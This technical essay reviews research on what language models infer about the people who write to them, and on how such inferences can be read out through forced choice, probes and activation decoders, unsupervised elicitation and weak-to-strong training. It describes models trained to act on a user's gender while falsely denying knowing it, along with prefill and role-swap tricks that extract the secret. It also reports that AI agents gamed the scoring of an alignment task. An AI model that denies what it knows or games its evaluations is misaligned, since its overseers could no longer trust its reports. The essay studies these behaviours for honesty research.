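The simplest method is forced choice, in which the researcher lists the possible answers and asks the model for a single letter. *Truesight* recommends this because a model that declines to speculate about personal characteristics gives no signal. Models can favour an option for its position in the list, so the researcher should repeat the question with the options in different orders. Forced choice discourages refusals and claims of inability, but a model that gives people the answer they expect can still do so, for example by picking "San Francisco".

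Reading the probabilities of the options gives more detail. Suppose the model's reply would begin with a refusal 90% of the time, with "South Africa" 8% of the time and with "San Francisco" 2% of the time. A user would almost always see a refusal. To compare only the listed options, divide each one's probability by their total:

P(a | one of the options) = p(a) / Σₖ p(k)

Here p(a) is the probability of option a, and the sum runs over all the options. South Africa gets 0.08 / 0.10, or 80%. The researcher should also ask the same question without the message, because a model may favour some places whatever it reads. If South Africa gets 20% without the message, the message raised the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16.

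This method still measures which answer the model tends to give. If training on ratings has taught it to answer "San Francisco", that option's probability will have risen too. A researcher could test the base model instead, as janus did with Gwern's comment. That shows what the model could infer before anyone rated its replies, but the chat model may have changed since.

Continuations avoid asking about the attribute at all. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, call the result a "revealed belief". If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro has assumed that the user lives in France or somewhere nearby. Their procedure has four steps:

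1. Add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence.
2. Let the model reply several times.
3. Have another model judge which value of the attribute each reply assumes, with "none of the above" among the options.
4. Average the judgments and, where possible, compare them with replies to the same question without the evidence about the user.

The added question can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked two Llama models, made by Meta, to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two requests that worked for gender, one for an imaginary Wikipedia information box about the user and one for an imaginary obituary. Both worked only on the smaller model.

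These questions also concern the user, who isn't always the author. If a woman pastes in a letter from her father and asks what to wear to a wedding, the reply should depend on her, not her father. To find out what the model infers about the father, a researcher would have to continue the letter, for instance by adding "I've lived all my life in" and reading the probabilities the model assigns to different places.

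A linear probe bypasses the model's words. The researcher runs the model on many texts by authors whose attribute is known, records the activations at a chosen point and fits a set of weights to them:

P(attribute | x) = σ(θ · x)

The vector x holds the activations, θ holds one weight for each activation, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the weights on new texts.

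A probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit chance patterns in its training texts. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) guarded against this when it used 120 messages to test whether a small Qwen model represents what kind of response the sender wants. Each probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on an eighth. A program that only counted words scored 48% on the unseen phrasings, about the same as guessing, while the probe did much better. The paper also refitted the probe with shuffled labels to measure how well it could score by chance. A probe for an author attribute needs similar controls, and its test texts need both new authors and new topics. If all the men in the training set write about football, the probe may be detecting the topic rather than the author's gender.

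### Probes on a chatbot's users

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that used probes to detect what a chatbot inferred about its users. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, which Meta released in 2023.

No suitable collection of real conversations recorded the users' attributes, so Chen and colleagues had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and fitted probes to the activations at the end of that phrase. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

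Those figures depend on how obvious the invented users were. Chen and colleagues instructed the role-playing model to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. When they used GPT-4 to check the conversations, it identified the assigned gender in 93% of them from the text alone. The probes show that the chatbot's activations contain information about stereotyped users, but a human reader would probably have spotted most of it too.

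Chen and colleagues then displayed the probes' readings on a dashboard while 19 people chatted with the model. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the system was inferring facts about them or that its inferences were so accurate.

The 78% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a display that always showed "adult, female, college or beyond" would have averaged about 86%. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and the dashboard put everyone from 18 to 64 in one age group, so that display would have been right about age and education for practically everyone. It would have been right about gender for 58%, since 11 participants were women. Accuracy rose during the conversations, so the model was picking up some information, but the test can't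 show that it inferred more than one could guess from knowing who volunteers for such studies. Over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

The dashboard's wrong readings may be more informative than its correct ones. One man noticed that the dashboard listed him as female and that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which a reading was wrong about the person but matched how the model behaved. The probe had apparently detected the model's own mistaken inference.

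### Turning activations into sentences

A probe tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. More recent methods, starting with *LatentQA* (2024), train a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations in ordinary words. The decoder receives the activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

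Choi and colleagues trained decoders for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They wrote prompts that told the model something about the user, such as how often the user exercises, and then asked it for advice. They kept only the examples in which the model's replies fitted that information. The decoders learned to recover the attribute from the model's activations on the user's question, without being given the sentence that stated it.

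Choi and colleagues tested the decoders on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using the users' survey answers about themselves as ground truth. For the smaller model, they used only conversations in which the imaginary information box and obituary implied the same gender.

| Method, smaller model | Agreement with the user's real gender |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 56% |
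| Decoder | 61% |

The same decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases, so it predicted the assumption behind the model's replies better than it predicted users' real genders. It also predicted that assumption better than a linear probe trained on users' real genders did. Probes are commonly trained on ground truth in this way. Such a probe is fitted to whatever in the activations best predicts the real attribute, and the model's replies may depend on something else.

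When asked directly, the larger model gave the user's real gender 26% of the time in free answers and only 6% in multiple choice. Guessing "male" or "female" at random would score close to 50%, so in multiple choice the model must nearly always have declined or picked another option. Offering a fixed set of answers can therefore fail to make a model name a gender. Choi and colleagues note that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve. But the decoder scored only 47% on this model, also no better than chance. It scored higher than the direct questions because it named a gender more often, which doesn't show that it recovered a correct inference missing from the model's answers.

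*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) made the decoder easier to check. An encoder compresses the activations at each token into 16 active "concepts" out of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those, so a researcher can look up which concepts led to an answer. With enough training, this system answered questions about users' gender and age, two attributes left out of its question-answering training, about as well as a decoder that received all the activations. However, in one of the examples the prompt stated that the user was a woman, so that example tests whether a decoder can recover a stated fact, which is much easier than recovering an inference from someone's prose.

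Researchers can also use the system to examine invented explanations. When the Llama model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was usually the user's safety, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts connected with liability were active. Huang and colleagues treat this as a speculative use of the method, and an active concept might have had no effect on the refusal. Still, a researcher could similarly compare a model's activations with its stated reasons for thinking that a text's author is a man.

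*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a decoder may use the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that text. This problem is especially serious for questions about authors. Someone who asks whether the model has inferred that a writer is male might get the decoder's own inference from the writer's words. This could be happening even when the decoder's answers match the model's mistakes, because Choi and colleagues start the decoder as a copy of the model it studies, and a copy would tend to make the same mistakes.

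The difficulty disappears if the text contains no evidence about the attribute. Researchers can arrange that by training the fact into the model.

### Models that deny what they know

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, to act on the user's gender while denying that they knew it. Each version learned from 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with replies that always suited a woman or always suited a man. No example stated the user's gender. Other examples taught the model to deny knowing it. When asked directly, the version trained on replies suited to a woman answers that it has no information about the user's gender and can't determine it from the conversation.

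To check that the models had learned the secret, Cywiński and colleagues asked them questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The original Gemma model scored about as well as guessing. The trained versions scored nearly as well as the original did when its prompt stated the gender, so in practice their denials were false.

The researchers then asked a smaller model to guess the secret, using various methods to help it. The most successful was to write the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model trained to deny the secret finish it. Another was to have that model write the user's next message instead of its own, since it had learned to deny the secret only in its own role. With either method, the smaller model guessed the right gender more than 90% of the time. Adding random noise to the activations helped very little.

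Methods that read the activations also helped, but less. One was the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as applying the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, which gives a list of words the model would be likely to produce if it stopped computing there. When the female version's answers denied any knowledge of the user's gender, the list sometimes contained words connected with women. The same readings from the original Gemma model didn't help, so the information came from the added training.

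Cywiński and colleagues found that reading the activations worked less well when they asked about the secret directly. They explain that a model that has learned to refuse such questions can do so without using the secret, so the secret may not be active at that moment. Similarly, a probe applied while a model declines to guess a writer's age might detect little, even though the model would use the age if it had to continue the text. It would be safer to apply the probe during a task that depends on the attribute.

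Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, later tried a general-purpose decoder on the same models. They trained it on about a million examples, none involving models with secrets. It beat the earlier activation-reading methods at finding the user's gender and on the study's two other tasks. In one of those, finding a secret word that the model hints at but never uses, it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method.

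These results show that a model can use a fact about a person while denying that it has the fact, and that outsiders can often recover the fact. They don't show that anyone can recover what a model infers from a person's prose. The female version learned to treat every user as a woman, even a man who mentions his beard, whereas a model inferring an author's gender has to respond to the particular text and may assign a probability of only 70%.

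A constant secret is also easier to test than an inference about an author. Cywiński and colleagues could compare their models with the original Gemma, which lacked the secret. No such comparison exists for author inference, because every capable model has learned some of the links between style and gender. A researcher would have to compare texts instead, such as letters on the same topic by men and women. Another of Cywiński and colleagues' model families is closer to author inference, because the model must decode a secret instruction in its prompt. But decoding an instruction exactly is very different from inferring an author's gender from hundreds of weak cues.

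The denial also came from training. The experimenters chose the false answer and taught it by example, as Mallen and colleagues did with their "Alice" and "Bob" models. Denials that arise from ordinary training on ratings might be harder to get around. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets that a model acquires less artificially may be spread more widely through its activations and harder to find.

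### Whether the model uses the information

A probe that reliably recovers an author's gender from a model's activations shows only that the information is present there. The probe might derive "female" from traces of the text's spelling and pronouns even if the model never does. A decoder could do this even more easily, since it is itself a language model.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their chatbot used the information by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each step of the reply:

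x′ = x + N v

Here v is the direction that a probe associates with, say, low socioeconomic status, and N sets the strength of the push. For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions and got two replies to each by pushing in opposite directions. GPT-4 judged which reply suited which kind of user. It was right for 28 of the 30 questions on gender and all 30 on age, where guessing would give about 15. The pushes changed content as well as tone. The chatbot normally offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

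Probes that were slightly less accurate at reading an attribute were better for changing it. The pushes worked for 28 questions on gender when they used probes fitted to the end of the user's last message, but for only 24 when they used the more accurate probes, fitted to the phrase about the user's gender. Some of what makes a probe accurate apparently has little effect on the reply.

Choi and colleagues found a larger gap. They adjusted the activations from a user's self-description in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". Then they put the altered activations back into the model and had it write the information box. When the decoder read every layer, the model's answer usually changed too. When the decoder read only one middle layer, the model's answer changed much less, even though this decoder had been about as good at reading attributes.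 In that case, the adjustment had probably changed the decoder's answer without altering what the model relied on.

They also ran the test in the other direction. They found small groups of neurons, between 8 and 26, that strongly affected which country the model assigned to a user. They then turned these neurons up without involving the decoder. In one of their prompts, the user describes eating kimchi stew every morning. If the researchers turn up the "France" neurons, a decoder that only reconstructed the text should still answer "South Korea". Instead, the decoder's answers tended to change with the model's. This is some of the best evidence that these decoders read more than the text, although turning up the neurons might also distort the text that a decoder would reconstruct.

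Pushing activations far enough towards "female" may have the same effect as adding "I am a woman" to the prompt. A change in the output then shows that the model can use such information, but not that it was using it before the push. Removing the information is a stricter test. If a model predicts "petrol" because it has inferred that the writer is British, erasing that inference should make "petrol" less likely, while erasing an unrelated direction of the same size should not. A researcher could also replace the activations for the British writer's passage with those from a matching passage by an American, much as Balcells and colleagues did with strings of letters.

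Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model "believes" something about the author as a person would. Choi and colleagues say that a model's true internal representation of a user may not be well defined, and they settle for predicting the model's behaviour. This may be enough for questions about honest reporting. Christiano and colleagues' informal test for whether a model knows something requires only that some feature of its computation track the fact and help it predict.

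But the feature also has to track the right fact. Most readers guessed that the 16-year-old boy was female because of his hearts and "loveyou". A model could hold one variable for his actual sex and another for the sex that readers would assume. The two would almost always agree for the stereotyped users that Chen and colleagues invented, so a probe trained on those users might have found either. Both could also affect the model's behaviour, since it might use the readers' assumption to predict how other people will reply to the boy. To tell which variable a probe has found, researchers have to test it on writers like him, whose real attribute is known and whom most readers get wrong.

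## Training a reporter when human labels are poor

Whether a model reports a writer's actual sex or the sex readers would assume depends on its training. Developers usually train with labels from people, and most of those labels would be wrong for the 16-year-old boy who posted hearts.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to do without any human labels. They included guessing an author's gender as a test task because they expected models to be far better at it than people. For this task, they compared people's guesses, the true answers, and the model's own answers as labels.

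### Pairs of blog posts

The texts came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a 2006 research collection that includes what the bloggers reported about themselves. Wen and colleagues paired a post by a man with a post by a woman and asked which was more likely to be the man's, so a random guess is right half the time.

For comparison, they hired five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing. The annotators labelled 48 pairs as training examples and 100 more to measure human accuracy. They were right on 53.8% of the training pairs and 60% of the test pairs.

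The 53.8% matches 129 correct labels out of 240 (five annotators, 48 pairs), so it is probably the average annotator's score and not a majority vote. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in seven. The 60% is better evidence that the annotators could do better than chance, but with only 100 pairs their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

The model was the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For the main results on this task, it learned from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

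| Where the example labels came from | Model's accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| True labels | 80.5% |
| The model itself, using Wen's method | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model | 77.0% |

The model did worse with the annotators' labels than with true labels. Wen and colleagues plot that result in a chart, but in the text they write only that human labels "fail to fully leverage" what the model can do.

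Even if the annotators' real accuracy was 70%, the model was clearly more accurate. *Truesight* cites the result as superhuman performance, but a comparison with five freelancers can't establish that. In the studies by Nguyen and Flekova, individual readers who saw 20 or more tweets guessed the writer's sex correctly 71–76% of the time, although one blog post may give a reader less evidence.

### Internal coherence maximisation

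Wen's method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), assumes that a pretrained model already has the concept in question. If it does, the correct labels should make sense to the model as a set, so that it could work out any one of them from the rest. ICM searches for a set of labels with a high score:

U(D) = α · Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled examples, xᵢ is one example and yᵢ is its label. The sum, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, is high when the model assigns each label a high probability given all the other labelled examples. I(D) is the number of contradictions, and α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to that number.

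Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about harmlessness, such as "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse. Four blog posts show the same thing for authors. Suppose a man wrote post A, about football, and a woman wrote post B, about her children. Another man wrote post C, about his children, and another woman wrote post D, about football. The model has to label four claims true or false:

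1. A is more likely than B to be by a man.
2. B is more likely than A to be by a man.
3. C is more likely than D to be by a man.
4. D is more likely than C to be by a man.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The table scores four of the 16 possible sets of labels, using α = 1. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a set have the same probability.

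| Labels for claims 1–4 | Meaning | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | Men wrote A and C (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, false, true | Men wrote the football posts | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| False, true, false, true | Men wrote B and D | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
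| All true | Impossible | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

Calling every claim true makes each label easy to predict, because the model can copy the others. It also creates two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, once in each order. The correct labels score highest because this hypothetical model associates something in the style of A and C with men, and predicts labels from that pattern more easily than from the one about football. If the 0.90 and 0.70 were swapped, ICM would choose the football stereotype with an equally good score.

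Wen and colleagues usually start with α at 50, which makes contradictions count for much less. In this example, the impossible set would then score higher than the correct one, −14 against −21. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they also try to repair them directly during the search.

Trying every set of labels is impossible for more than a few dozen examples, so the search builds one up gradually:

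1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent ways of labelling both and take the one that scores best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undo it.
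5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label.

T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from its random start. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong in a test on common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately.

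### How strongly the human labels pulled

A reporter that perfectly imitated these five annotators would score about 60% on the blog posts. With ICM's labels, the model scored 79.7%, so it wasn't imitating them. It could still have been imitating a better reader, such as an expert in stylometry or an ideal judge.

Human labels should pull a model towards the answers humans would give, but accuracy alone can't show how far they do. Suppose the annotators are right on 60% of pairs, the model's own best answers are right on 80%, and the model scores 70% with the annotators' labels in its prompt. It might have given the annotators' answer on half the pairs and its own best answer on the rest, which would make it partly a human simulator. Or the bad examples might have confused it, so that it guessed at random on a third of the pairs and gave its own best answer on the rest. Either would produce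 a score of 70%.

The human labels may have confused the model, because labels that are 53.8% correct are nearly random. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-ran the gender task in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and found that examples with random labels made the model significantly less accurate than no examples. The annotators' labels could have lowered accuracy in the same way, without teaching the model anything about how people judge authors. Checking whether the model's wrong answers matched the annotators' wrong answers would help settle this. Wen and colleagues had five human labels for each of the 100 test pairs, but they report only accuracy.

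The kind of error in the labels evidently matters. On their other tasks, Wen and colleagues corrupted true labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's labels. The model always learned substantially more from ICM's labels, and they suspect this is because those labels fit the model's own understanding better. Human errors that follow a stereotype might also fit the model's understanding of how people think, which would make them easier to learn than random errors. Flekova's word-counting classifier picked up its readers' bias, although their votes were mostly right and training on them lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

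GPT-4o provides a rough test of whether ordinary chat training limits this skill to the human level. Its developers trained it on human ratings, yet training Llama on GPT-4o's labels brought it to 77.0% on gender, far above what the annotators managed. But on another of Wen's tasks, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4o's labels did no better than human ones (65.2% and 65.5%, against 68.0% for ICM). Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's human training data limits its judgment of replies. Raters have presumably judged millions of replies and very few guesses about bloggers' gender, so the 77.0% shows only that general training on ratings didn't reduce this particular skill to the human level.

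### What survived a re-run

Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought their results were "too good to be true". They repeated the experiment on several datasets and deleted the true labels from the files before running the method. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Shrivastava and colleagues got worse results. When they ran Wen's published code on the blog posts, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. On the chatbot replies, it rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. They confirmed with Wen's team that they had used the same settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Someone without true labels can't stop the search when accuracy peaks, because they can't measure accuracy.

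More importantly, Shrivastava and colleagues found that before seeing any examples, the model was right about 75% of the time on the blog posts, compared with about 65% in Wen's experiment. True labels raised this to only about 78%. They aren't sure why their numbers differ from Wen's, but the wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. Wen's prompts ended with a stray space. Llama's vocabulary normally attaches a space to the start of the next word, so after "The capital of France is" plus a space, the model tends to continue with a number of kilometres instead of "Paris".

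Bootstrapping closed the remaining three-point gap with the least computing. The model labels some pairs without help, and those answers become the examples in its next prompt. One round was enough to match true labels. ICM took far more computing because it re-checks every existing label each time it adds one.

The re-run casts doubt on ICM but strengthens the finding that matters most for honest reporting. Llama could beat the annotators by about 15 points when asked in a suitable format, without anyone extracting the answer from its activations or training it on the truth. On this question the base model already behaves more like a direct translator than like a simulator of ordinary readers, but it remains unknown how much training on human labels would change that. A prompt with 48 nearly random examples is a very mild form of such training.

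### Weak models as teachers

Researchers can also study poor supervision without recruiting people. In 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong pretrained models only on the answers of weaker ones and checked whether the student outdid its teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. It often did. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student at the level of GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 recovered a substantial fraction of the difference between them. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

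PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student scores 0 if it only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with true labels. Wen's gender result is (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60), or 0.96, if we treat the annotators as the teacher, although ICM never used their labels.

A student can score above 0 only if it disagrees with its teacher where the teacher is wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a family of theoretical results that quantify the benefit of disagreement. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the amount by which the two disagree, plus a correction term. A perfect human simulator never disagrees with its human teacher, so its error is the same as the teacher's.

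It is less clear why a student's answers would differ from the labels it was trained to match. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* lists several explanations from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or training stops before it learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If early stopping is the main reason, longer training would make the student copy its teacher's answers instead of reporting its own inferences.

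*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine what the student inherits. In its simplified mathematical setting, only the part of the teacher's error that the student can reproduce does harm. This is a reason to doubt that results with weak models as teachers carry over to human teachers. GPT-2's mistakes may be hard for a larger model to reproduce because they follow no pattern in its training data. But that data contains many human mistakes, so the larger model can probably predict that readers will assume a girl wrote a text containing hearts and "loveyou".

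Later work has tried to make students rely more on themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a 2023 technique that adds a term to the training loss to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions. The 2025 paper stresses checking whether the strong model already knows the answer.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much larger gain. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then worked on the problem for five more days, a total of 800 hours of agent time, and reached 0.97. Part of that may not reflect real progress, since Anthropic says the agents sometimes gamed the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production".

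### Gaps that experimenters built in

The gap between knowledge and answer is clearer in the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues than in the blog task. The experimenters chose the rule behind every "Bob" answer, so they could tell exactly when a model was following it. The blog task has the advantage that its errors came from real people, but Wen's annotators followed no known rule, and their errors may have been mostly noise.

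More recent experiments also use artificial models with built-in gaps. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Questioning the model and reading its activations were both effective ways to recover the word. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the main one knows, instead of attaching a separate decoder. Such experiments are good for testing tools because the experimenter knows what the tool should find.

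### The most salient distinction may not be the truth

ICM rewards labels that follow a single rule natural to the model, whether or not that rule produces true labels. Wen and colleagues showed this problem in a harmless case by inventing a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asking the model which of two poems was better. ICM matched the judge's preferences no better than chance, because mentioning the sun plays no part in how the model rates poems.

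Poor labels are a worse problem when the model readily learns a rule other than reporting the truth and applies it confidently. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a probe to give confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. A probe that tracks who actually wrote a post meets this condition, but so does one that tracks what most readers believe, since anyone who says "a man wrote this" will reject "a woman wrote this". In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can find a probe that tracks something other than the truth, such as whether a statement agrees with the views of a character in the prompt.

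Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability overcomes this weakness, and ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points on their three standard tasks. But Shrivastava and colleagues report that a probe built on mutual predictability did only about as well as CCS. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) also treats ICM and similar methods as a preference for labels that are simple to describe, given what the pretrained model has learned. Christiano and colleagues' objection to penalising complexity therefore applies to these methods, since what people would say could be simpler to describe than what is true.

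In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods under harder conditions. The methods included bootstrapping, CCS and probes trained on easy questions with known answers. The last column of the table gives a parallel for questions about authors, which the paper didn't study.

| Difficulty | Test | Result | Parallel for authors |
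|---|---|---|---|
| Something is more salient than truth | A character in the prompt endorses one of two maths solutions, chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy | A football post by a woman |
| Nearly all training examples have the same answer | Recognising malicious computer commands after seeing 99–100% safe ones | No method that learned from those examples exceeded an AUC of 0.75 | A forum where almost everyone is a man |
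| Some questions have no definite answer | Political value judgments mixed with maths problems | Methods were about as confident on politics as on maths | A post with no evidence about its author |

Another of their tests used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. The question in the prompt was clearly whether a statement was factually correct, but almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

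Wen's blog task avoids all these difficulties because every pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, so every question has an answer and the answers are balanced. Someone had to know the bloggers' genders to build these pairs, so the true labels helped ICM even though it never saw them. Nobody could build such pairs from posts whose writers' genders were unknown.

Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM, which takes more compute, and they tested no method that fine-tunes the model. Combining many probes helped in some cases, as did mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, but neither remedy was reliable. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no true answers to check against.

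The best evidence for Wen's position comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Many people believe the wrong answers, so a human simulator should do badly, yet ICM led to 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for true labels. However, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for this task may leak information about the true labels, because it forces two answers to share a label whenever their true labels match. If the model can tell that one answer is absurd, the rule may then reveal the correct label for others it was unsure about.

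None of these tests trains a model on mistakes that real people share and then checks whether it repeats them. In the comments on the announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a reader asked whether ICM was meant as a solution to eliciting latent knowledge. Another commenter replied that it was at least related, but that much would depend on how ICM performs when an AI knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

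## An experiment that would separate the two reporters

To find out whether a model repeats mistakes that real people share, researchers need texts on which most readers give the same wrong answer and the model can infer the right one. They can then train the model to answer questions about authors and see which answer it gives. The experiment has five steps:

1. Collect texts by private individuals whose attributes are on record.
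2. Have several people read each text and guess the attribute.
3. Measure the model's own best guess for each text, and confirm that it is right more often than the readers' answer.
4. Train a reporter, either on texts that people judge correctly or on people's answers to all the texts.
5. Score the reporter on new texts where the model's best guess and the readers' answer differ.

Mallen and colleagues used similar scoring in some of their tests. They scored probes only on examples where "Alice" and "Bob" gave different answers, so a score of 1 meant the probe matched Alice's correct answers and 0 meant it matched Bob's errors. In the author experiment, real readers would take Bob's place.

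### Texts, readers and the model's best guess

Recruited authors are better than bloggers because researchers can ask them directly for their sex, age and native language, and because texts that have never been online can't be in the model's training data. Researchers should also ask men and women to write about the same topics. If all the men wrote about football and all the women about their children, the stereotype would always be right and readers would make few useful mistakes.

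Nine people then read each text, and the majority's guess is the human-predicted answer. The most useful texts are those on which at least eight of the nine agree, although some of this agreement will be due to chance. If all nine readers guessed at random between two answers, at least eight would agree on about 4% of texts, or 20 in 500. A second panel would identify most of these chance agreements.

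Researchers should also check that the model can learn the readers' mistakes, by explicitly training a copy to predict their votes. In one of Mallen's datasets, "Bob" was supposed to treat the largest city in a region as its capital, but the models had trouble learning that error. If the copy can't predict when readers will be wrong, a reporter may avoid their mistakes only because the model couldn't learn them.

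The model's best guess has to come from a source other than the reporter, such as forced choice or the base model's probabilities, and researchers should record it before training begins. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one most probable according to the system's beliefs, whether or not it is true. By that definition, a direct translator repeats the model's mistakes and won't get a perfect score.

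### The disagreement set in numbers

Suppose there are 500 texts, the attribute has two possible values, and the readers and the model make their mistakes independently. Suppose also that the readers' answer is right for 60% of the texts and the model's best guess is right for 80%, roughly what Wen and colleagues found for pairs of blog posts. These figures, and those calculated from them below, are illustrative.

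| | Readers right | Readers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 240 texts | 160 texts |
| Model wrong | 60 texts | 40 texts |

The readers and the model disagree on 220 of the 500 texts (44%). The model is right on 160 of these and the readers on the other 60. On these 220 texts, a direct translator would score 73% because it gives the model's answer, and a human simulator would score 27% because it gives the readers' answer. Over all 500 texts, they would score 80% and 60%, so restricting the test to disagreements widens the gap from 20 points to 45.

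The model's 160 correct answers on these 220 texts can't all be luck, because guessing would get about 110 right, give or take 15. But some of them could be. If the 60 wrong answers were random guesses, about 60 of the correct ones probably were too. Keeping only the texts where the model assigns its answer a high probability would remove many of these lucky guesses.

The independence assumption is probably false, since a text with few clues is hard for both the model and the readers. Let c be the share of all texts on which the readers are right and the model is wrong. The model's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than the readers', so the disagreement set makes up 0.20 + 2c of the texts. Because the model is wrong on 20% of texts, c can range from 0 to 0.20.

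| How the mistakes overlap | Disagreement set | Direct translator (95% range) | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong only where readers are also wrong | 20% (100 texts) | 100% (96–100%) | 0% |
| Independent mistakes | 44% (220 texts) | 73% (67–79%) | 27% |
| The model and readers are never wrong on the same text | 60% (300 texts) | 67% (61–72%) | 33% |

With 500 texts, sampling error is therefore too small to make a pure direct translator indistinguishable from a pure human simulator, however their mistakes overlap. The ranges assume that each text has a different author. If each author wrote five texts, the ranges would be wider because texts by the same author would provide partly the same evidence.

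### What different training labels reward

The same figures show how well each reporter would match different sets of training labels.

| Training texts and labels | Direct translator matches | Human simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| Only texts that the readers and the model both get right | 100% | 100% |
| All texts that the readers get right | 80% | 100% |
| All texts, labelled with the readers' answers | 56% | 100% |
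| All texts, labelled with the true answers | 80% | 60% |

Training on all 300 texts that people judge correctly favours the human simulator, even though every label is true. The model's best guess is wrong for 60 of them, so training penalises the direct translator on those 60 but never the human simulator. The problem doesn't arise in the vault example, where the predictor is right about what happened to the diamond. With authors, researchers have to drop the 60 texts to learn which reporter training produces when the labels favour neither.

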